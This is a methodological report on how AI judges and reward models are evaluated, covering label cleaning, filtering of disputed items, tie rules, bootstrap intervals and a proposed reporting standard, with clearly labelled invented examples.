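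*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI judges before and after label correction. The judges decide whether a document supports a statement. The researchers assembled 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and had four language models check them. People inspected an example if at least one model disagreed with the human label and three AI judges approved that model's reasoning. Of the 344 examples inspected, 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and in the other 68 the language model was wrong. The researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples.

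The scores below are macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one score for each of the two classes, then averages the two scores. Ranks among the nine judges are in brackets. The last column shows scores on the ambiguous examples alone, with their original labels.

| Judge | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Ambiguous examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
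| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6) | 81.2 (6) | 7.5 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, drops from second place to fifth. It was 0.7 points ahead of o1 before the cleaning and 4.2 points behind afterwards. Random errors in 7% of the labels would shrink a gap by only about 13%, so they can't explain the reversal. The doubtful labels must have matched MiniCheck's verdicts much more often than o1's.

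One possible reason is that MiniCheck has learned to label borderline statements the way these datasets' annotators do. Another is that the researchers treated an example as suspect only if a general-purpose language model disagreed with its label, so other general-purpose models probably disagreed with many of the same labels. The last column strongly suggests this, since o1 scores 9.4 on the ambiguous examples and a coin toss would score about 50. Removing these examples eliminates many cases that counted against o1 and few that counted against MiniCheck.

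Seo and colleagues saw this risk and did not rank the four models that did the checking. But o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may make similar mistakes. Wrong labels that all four models agreed with never reached a human checker. Two people had to agree on each of the 117 corrections, so these are real improvements, and the new ranking is probably more accurate than the old one. But MiniCheck's drop of three places may be too large. Having people check a random sample of the other 1,405 examples would show how many errors the models missed.

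### Dropping disputed pairs

Dropping doubtful items takes much less work than correcting them. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, had a language model write short Python programs that score answers on features such as word overlap with the question. They compared these programs with prompted judges on five preference datasets. Before the comparison, they removed pairs that human raters had tied, pairs with equal quality ratings and pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. They argue that accuracy on such pairs measures annotation noise instead of the judge's quality.

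The argument is sound when no right verdict exists, but some disputed pairs differ in subtle ways that a good judge should notice. Huang and colleagues don't report results on the unfiltered data, so we don't know how filtering affected their ranking. A made-up case shows what could happen.

| Judge | Clear pairs (70% of items) | Close pairs (30%) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful judge | 95% | 70% | 87.5% |
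| Crude judge | 90% | 52% | 78.6% |

Dropping the close pairs reduces the careful judge's lead from 9 points to 5. If the crude judge scored 96% on the clear pairs, it would rank first after the filtering, although it does little better than chance on the close pairs.

Suppose that 30% of the labels on the close pairs are wrong. By the formula above, the measured gap on those pairs is then 7 points instead of 18. That is still larger than the gap on the clear pairs, but it is harder to measure because the judges disagree on many more of the close pairs, so chance affects the result more. An average close pair is then slightly less useful than a clear one for telling the two judges apart, whereas with correct labels it would be about twice as useful. Where the budget allows, collecting more ratings for disputed pairs is therefore better than discarding them.

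In the filtered tests, the programs averaged 78.1% and the best prompted judge, GPT-5, averaged 85.7%. Programs that count words and sentences probably struggle most with subtle differences, so the real gap may be wider. The filter also can't work the same way on all five datasets, because two have labels from GPT-4 alone and so have no disagreement between human annotators to filter on.

### Keeping only disputed pairs

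Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, selected items in the opposite direction, favoring disagreement. They had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, then kept the 11,524 pairs on which at least a third of the judges that gave a definite verdict chose the less popular response. Average agreement between two judges was 74.0% on the full set and 49.8% on this subset.

The selection rule guarantees a result like this. If all 21 judges give a verdict and split 14 to 7, 112 of the 210 pairs of judges agree, or 53%. With the closest possible split, 11 to 10, 48% agree. Average agreement on the selected response pairs must therefore fall between these values, whatever the judges are like. Cao and colleagues point this out, and they use the subset to find out why judges disagree. They found that judges still agreed on 84.3% of comparisons of single qualities, such as which response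 was clearer.

A subset like this would be risky for ranking judges. It is efficient because it contains many pairs that separate the candidates, but it leaves out pairs that only one of the 21 judges gets right, so the best judge would get no credit for spotting what all the others missed. A weak judge also wouldn't lose anything for mistakes that only it makes. The ranking would depend, too, on which other judges helped select the pairs.

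### When a narrower test is the right one

A narrow test isn't a problem if the judge will only be used for a narrow task. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (Deviyani and Diaz, 2025) illustrates this with three hypothetical metrics in three contexts, such as the outputs of three different systems.

| Accuracy in | Metric A | Metric B | Metric C |
|---|---|---|---|
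| Context X | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Context Y | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Context Z | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 50% |

A and B have the same average, but B is safer if the context is unknown. C has the worst average but is the best choice for anyone working only in context Z.

They then tested real metrics by damaging the outputs of translation and speech recognition systems, for example by deleting a word or swapping two. They counted a metric as correct when it scored the original above the damaged copy. In translation, every metric's accuracy varied significantly with the system that produced the text, and the ranking of the metrics changed too. In speech recognition, accuracy also varied, but the ranking changed less often.

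The metrics also did worse on lower-quality translations, so a benchmark with only good translations would overstate how well the metrics work for someone developing a weak system.

This method needs no human labels, but detecting damage such as a missing word is easier than predicting which of two complete translations people prefer. The type of damage can also favour particular metrics. For example, ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ignores their order, so it can never detect a swap in word order. Deviyani and Diaz therefore applied four randomly chosen kinds of damage to each text.

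### A single bad system

A benchmark's items can also be whole systems, as in contests between translation systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that the results of tests of translation metrics depended heavily on which translations the tests included, and that outliers often led to false confidence in a metric.

For example, suppose people give four systems scores of 80, 81, 82 and 83, and a metric gives them 41, 43, 40 and 42. The Pearson correlation is exactly zero, so the metric is useless for choosing among these four. Adding a terrible system that people score 50 and the metric scores 20 raises the correlation to 0.99. The metric separates the terrible system from the good ones, but it still can't rank the good ones, and that ranking is usually what people want to know.

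Leaving out the bad system makes the test both narrower and more informative. In the made-up case with clear and close pairs, narrowing the test removed the most informative items. The cases differ because the outlier is an easy item with a huge influence on the result.

### Judging answers and ranking systems

Many people use AI judges to compare chatbots rather than individual answers. Benchmarks such as RewardBench score judges on individual verdicts, so choosing a judge by its RewardBench score assumes that the most accurate judge also ranks chatbots best. This assumption can be wrong if the judge's errors favour one chatbot.

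Suppose chatbot X gives the better answer to 55% of prompts and chatbot Y to 45%. Judge A is wrong on 20% of the prompts, regardless of which chatbot did better. It gives X

0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 53%

of the wins, so it ranks the chatbots correctly. Judge B is wrong on only 10% of the prompts, but always in favour of Y. It gives X 45% of the wins and ranks the chatbots the wrong way round. The formula for random label errors applies here too, because evenly spread mistakes shrink the difference between two systems but don't reverse it.

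*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested how well AI judges rank systems. It had 48 judges score the answers of 63 systems to 500 difficult prompts. Eight judges were reward models, and the other 40 came from prompting ten language models in four ways each. The study combined each judge's scores into a ranking of the systems and compared it with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena.

The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, and the tenth best, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 0.78. This means they ordered about 91% and 89% of system pairs the same way people did. These figures are slightly high because the table shows each model with the prompt and averaging method that worked best for it. A reward model with 8 billion parameters came second with 0.82, the same score as GPT-4o.

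Better judges on RewardBench were not always better at ranking systems. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the two tests use different prompts and responses, and the language models got a slightly different instruction in each. Gera and colleagues add that some newer reward models may be overfitted to RewardBench, whose leaderboard their developers want to climb. The direct test of this conversion would be to calculate both kinds of accuracy from the same verdicts, but the researchers couldn't do that because the human votes don't cover the answers that the judges scored.

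The study gives better evidence that judges' errors are unevenly spread. Most judges strongly favoured the model Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38th among the judges. Judges with larger biases of this kind tended to rank systems less well (the correlation between the size of a judge's biases and its tau was −0.56).

Some judges also exaggerated the differences between systems. When people preferred the stronger of two systems about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Such a judge would often disagree with individual voters on single answers. But the exaggeration may help when ranking systems, because a larger difference is visible in a smaller sample. More decisive judges did tend to have a higher tau, with a correlation of 0.55 between decisiveness and tau.

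The best format also depended on the task. For every judge except GPT-4o, asking for a score from 0 to 100, or for one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good", gave better system rankings than asking the judge to compare each answer with one from a fixed reference model. Five labels produce many ties, which would greatly lower a judge's score on a benchmark of single pairs under the strict tie rule. Yet Qwen2.5-72B came first with this format. Across 500 prompts, the answers that a judge labels differently are enough to separate most systems.

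## What an evaluation of judges should report

Readers can learn little from a judge's score without knowing the tie rule, the set of items and the other conversions behind it, but evaluators often omit some of these. Three papers propose what evaluators should report. Norman and colleagues propose a Minimum Viable Validation Protocol. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) gives rules for leaderboards that rank chatbots by an AI judge's verdicts. Landesberg lists checks for judges that pick the best of several responses to one prompt.

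| What to report | Norman and colleagues | Ayyagari | Landesberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement corrected for chance | Yes | No | No |
| Effect of answer order | Yes | No | No |
| Repeated runs | At least 3 | At least 5 | No |
| Comparison with a second source | Another benchmark | Another family of judge | No |
| Uncertainty of differences | No | Yes | No |
| Judge tie rate | No | No | Yes |
| Accuracy at picking the best response | No | No | Yes |
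| Results of each run | No | Yes | No |
| Cut-points, exclusions, category weights | No | No | No |

### What the proposals rest on

Norman and colleagues base their protocol on the test of 21 judges. Its most distinctive step is a warning about judges that are consistent but biased. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, so it gave nearly the same verdicts every time, but it also had the strongest preference for one position.

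Norman and colleagues measure position bias by how far the first answer's win rate is from 50%. This can miss a judge that is sensitive to order without favouring either position. Swapping the answers changed 18.1% of MiniMax M2.7's verdicts and 18.9% of Qwen's, but MiniMax's position bias was only 2 points, compared with Qwen's 19. Some of MiniMax's changes are probably random, since it was also less consistent when rerun. Evaluators should also report the share of verdicts that change after a swap, which Norman and colleagues measured but left out of their protocol.

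They also report each agreement score without an interval, because they tested every item in the benchmark instead of a sample. The score measures how a judge did on those items, but not how it would do on new ones.

Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on the answers of ten chatbots, with the sampling temperature at zero. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of verdicts, while two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13%. This is good evidence that evaluators should measure stability separately for each judge.

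The case for putting the five-run minimum first is weaker. With one run of Gemini as judge per prompt, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring chatbots on the leaderboard were too close to separate. Those six pairs remained too close even after the judge's randomness was removed from the calculation, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of prompts. Money is therefore usually better spent on new items than on more runs, although an existing benchmark may have no more labelled items to buy.

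Landesberg's evidence comes mainly from the best-of-four test. GPT-5 agreed with the reference on 67.6% of the pairs that neither scored as a tie, but on only 55.2% when ties earned half credit. It picked the best of four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. A further test shows why evaluations should report tie rates alongside accuracy. Adjusting judges' scores for response length broke ties and raised recovery by 2.6 points on average, but lowered agreement on decided pairs by 3.7 points.

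Even the measures that Landesberg recommends depend on the choice of items. Adding a deliberately bad response to each prompt raised GPT-5's recovery from 21.0% to 67.2% without changing its ratings of the other responses. Landesberg recommends testing on responses that are as similar to one another as those the judge will evaluate in use. Evaluators would also need to report which responses they added or removed.

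### Applying Ayyagari's rules to judges

Ayyagari's study ranks chatbots and doesn't test whether the verdicts are right. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would be perfectly stable, even when that answer is wrong. Several of the rules still work for a leaderboard that ranks judges instead of chatbots, if it scores each verdict as right or wrong against a reference label.

The most useful is the paired bootstrap, which works like this for two judges:

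1. Draw items at random from the benchmark, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original. If several items share a prompt, draw whole prompts.
2. For each item drawn, take one run from each judge and score both verdicts.
3. Calculate the difference between the judges' scores, and repeat thousands of times.

The interval is the middle 95% of these differences. If it includes zero, the leaderboard should show the judges as tied. If the published score is an average over several runs, the second step should resample that same number of runs and average them.

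Repeating runs, switching off caching and publishing every run's results also make sense for judges. Five runs provide little information about any single item, since a judge could give the same verdict in all five and still be one that gives a different verdict more than 40% of the time. The runs are more informative when averaged over a benchmark.

When a leaderboard ranks the judges themselves, the closest equivalent to using judges from two families is using a second source of reference labels. For SummEval, that would mean ranking judges by their agreement with the experts' ratings, and again by their agreement with the crowd workers' ratings.

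### A reporting standard

The ten entries proposed below cover the conversions in this report. They draw on the three papers and on the failures found in other studies.

| Entry | What to state | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Version, split and identifiers of the scored items | Two papers used different halves of JudgeBench |
| Exclusions | Number and reason, separately for each judge | A filter removed close pairs, or one judge skipped hard ones |
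| Cut-point | Its value, the class of ratings exactly on it, and how many there are | Moving the cut by one step reverses two judges |
| Tie rates | Share of ties in the reference labels and for each judge | A judge looks accurate because it rarely decides |
| Tie rule | Formula, including contradictory and unusable verdicts | The rule, not the choice of winners, explains a lead |
| Category weights | Weight and number of items for each category | A small category decides the ranking |
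| Answer order | Fixed, random or both, with the share of verdicts that change | Every right answer was in first place |
| Paired differences | Interval for the gap between judges, grouped by prompt | A lead could easily be chance |
| Alternatives | Rankings under other reasonable choices | The winner depends on a single choice |
| Item-level outputs | Each judge's raw verdict or score, with the original human ratings | Calculation errors, and problems nobody checked for |

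The evaluator should also publish the prompt, rating scale and reasoning settings, because changing any of these can change the verdicts.

An evaluation should report the number of unusable verdicts separately because they can be common. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, the program could not read a verdict in about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies, mostly because the reply reached the length limit before giving one. Requiring a structured reply almost eliminated the problem. An evaluator who dropped such replies without saying so would be testing that judge on fewer items than the other judges.

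Item-level outputs are the most valuable entry because other people can use them to recalculate most of the rest. They can also reveal problems with the items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives an example from a test of simple deduction, with questions such as which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. When the researchers grouped 1,000 questions by which models got them right, the groups largely matched the correct answers. One group contained all the questions whose answer was "sheep", and another contained almost all those whose answer was "wolf". The scores therefore partly reflected which animals the models tended to name. The same analysis of a judge benchmark might show that scores depend on answer length or position.

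### An invented example

In this invented example, two judges rate replies to customers. Maple, a prompted model, gives whole-number ratings, and Cedar, a reward model, gives decimals.

| Entry | Invented report |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Picking one of two replies, with a coin toss for ties |
| Dataset | ReplyPairs 1.2, 600 pairs, one per prompt; identifiers attached |
| Exclusions | 20 duplicates and 80 reference ties, leaving 500 pairs for both judges |
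| Cut-point | A reply wins if its mean human rating is at least 0.5 higher; 120 pairs are exactly on the cut |
| Tie rates | Reference labels 14% (80 of 580), Maple 20%, Cedar 1% |
| Tie rule | Half credit; 3 pairs with an unusable rating from Maple count as ties |
| Category weights | Every pair counts equally (400 complaints, 100 technical questions) |
| Answer order | Not applicable, because the judges rate each reply alone |
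| Paired difference | Maple 80.0%, Cedar 78.5%; difference 1.5 points, 95% interval −2.4 to 5.4 |
| Alternatives | See the next table |
| Item-level outputs | File with every human rating and both judges' scores |

Maple gets 350 pairs right, 50 wrong, and ties on 100. Cedar gets 390 right, 105 wrong, and ties on 5. The next table shows the effect of changing one choice at a time.

| Invented analysis | Maple's lead in points | 95% interval |
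|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.5 | −2.4 to 5.4 |
| Ties count as wrong | −8.0 | −12.6 to −3.4 |
| Ties left out | 8.7 | 4.6 to 12.9 |
| Pairs exactly on the cut left out | 2.5 | −1.8 to 6.8 |
| Categories weighted equally | −0.9 | −5.7 to 3.9 |

The data don't show which judge is better for the intended use. The cut-point and weights hardly matter, but the tie rule matters a lot. If staff reviewed every tie instead of tossing a coin, they would have 100 pairs to review with Maple, and Maple would get 87.5% of the others right. That might be worth the extra work.

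### What researchers and databases disclose now

Some papers already report part of this. Norman and colleagues published the random seed for the order of RewardBench's answers, so others can reproduce that order. They also promise to release every verdict, with the item, run and answer order. Those records should show why their exact match and kappa seem to cover different pairs. Ayyagari lists the missing verdicts (for example, 94 of 50,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Arena-Hard) and names a run that stopped early and was excluded.

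Category weights are often easy to find, and even DigitalOcean's tutorial on RewardBench 2 gives them. Raw verdicts are harder to get. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank*, a public collection of item-level results, has 92.1 million responses from 270 benchmarks, but only 4 are about reward modelling and 10 about preferences. How much a user can recalculate also varies between its datasets.

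| Dataset | Judges | Items | Listed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 188 | 1,824 | Right, wrong or a fraction for ties |
| JudgeBench | 19 | 350 | Right or wrong |
| JudgeTuning LMSys human agreement | 7 | 3,000 | Right or wrong |
| Preference Dissection | About 32 | 5,239 | Right or wrong |
| Indeterminacy Experiments | 9 | 4,284 | Original forced-choice and response-set judgments |

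The fractions for Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 show how many responses shared the top rating, so a user can apply a different tie rule. Item identifiers would show which 41 official items are missing from this copy.

Right-or-wrong scores don't distinguish a tie from a wrong choice. Tan and colleagues' JudgeBench counts both as errors, so giving ties half credit requires the raw replies. The analysis on its page also uses only 2,897 responses, although 19 judges and 350 items make 6,650 combinations. To compare judges fairly with data this incomplete, an evaluation has to use only the items they share or a model that adjusts for item difficulty.

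The Indeterminacy Experiments come closest to providing the data needed to study conversions. They include judgments in both formats, along with the prompts and input order. They also include SummEval's human ratings, which a researcher could use to test different cut-points.

*Every Eval Ever* (2026) introduces a common format for evaluation results, and the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* includes a folder for RewardBench. Item-level outputs are optional in this format, though, so a record may contain only totals.

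The EvalEval Coalition asks contributors to its Evaluation Cards for settings such as the reasoning budget, software version, test set and number of attempts. It doesn't list tie rules or cut-points, although the separate field for a scoring rubric could hold both. OpenEval, the database that accompanies *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, stores the original item separately from the version the model received, which is particularly useful for tracing conversions.

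### Choosing the main analysis in advance

Asking for alternative rankings also gives evaluators more results to choose from. In the invented example, Cedar's developer could publish only the score that counts ties as wrong, Maple's developer could publish only the score that leaves them out, and both could truthfully report a statistically significant lead.

Three tie rules, two cut-points and two sets of weights give 12 possible analyses. If two judges were equally good and the analyses were independent, the chance of finding at least one significant difference at the 5% level would be 46%. The real chance is lower because the analyses share the same verdicts, but still above 5%.

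The evaluator should choose one main analysis before seeing any judge's results, and publish that choice with a date. The main analysis should specify the items, exclusions, cut-point, tie rule, weights and measure of agreement. Alternative analyses can then show how much the conclusion depends on these choices, without anyone presenting the most favorable one as the main result afterwards.

Norman and colleagues did part of this by writing down seven predictions before testing the newest models and reporting that one, about RewardBench, was wrong. But they made the predictions after earlier rounds of testing and kept them in internal records, so outsiders can't check when they were written.

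A fixed plan can also be mistaken. Ayyagari first averaged all ten runs when estimating the effect of a judge's randomness, which made a single run look more reliable than it was. Ayyagari later corrected the calculation and explained the change. Evaluators should be free to make such corrections, provided they publish both the original and corrected results.

### One conversion cannot suit every use

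Another objection is that no main analysis can be right for everyone. Landesberg, for example, accepts overall correlation for ranking whole chatbots but not for choosing between responses to one prompt. A moderator who removes toxic comments needs a cutoff score, while someone who trains a chatbot may care about how far apart the scores are.

An evaluation of judges should state its intended use first and derive the main analysis from it. Visitors to a general leaderboard have different needs, so it should publish a default ranking and let them change the tie rule and weights. This requires keeping the raw verdicts. The default still matters, because most people will probably look only at that.

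### Releasing verdicts without exposing the test

Publishing item-level data can also leak a benchmark into the training data of future judges. If the questions are secret, publishing them would ruin the test. Publishing only identifiers and verdicts is much safer. The judges' written explanations should also stay private because they may quote the questions.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that openness can help against contamination, because developers can remove known test items from their training data and outsiders can look for signs that they didn't. This works only if developers cooperate or outsiders can detect contamination. The paper also suggests keeping some items hidden, giving access only to verified researchers, or delaying release. For a secret benchmark, the organisers could run the alternative analyses themselves and publish the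 totals.

Licences can also limit what an evaluator publishes. JudgeBench has a permissive MIT licence, but according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *JudgeTuning LMSys human agreement* page, the original data keep their own terms. The lab's *Preference Dissection* page lists a non-commercial licence and a ban on re-identifying people. If a licence forbids copying the text, an evaluator can often still publish verdicts with item identifiers, so that people who have the original dataset can match each verdict to its item. Terms that also restrict derived data or model outputs may rule this out, so the evaluator has to check them before promising a release.
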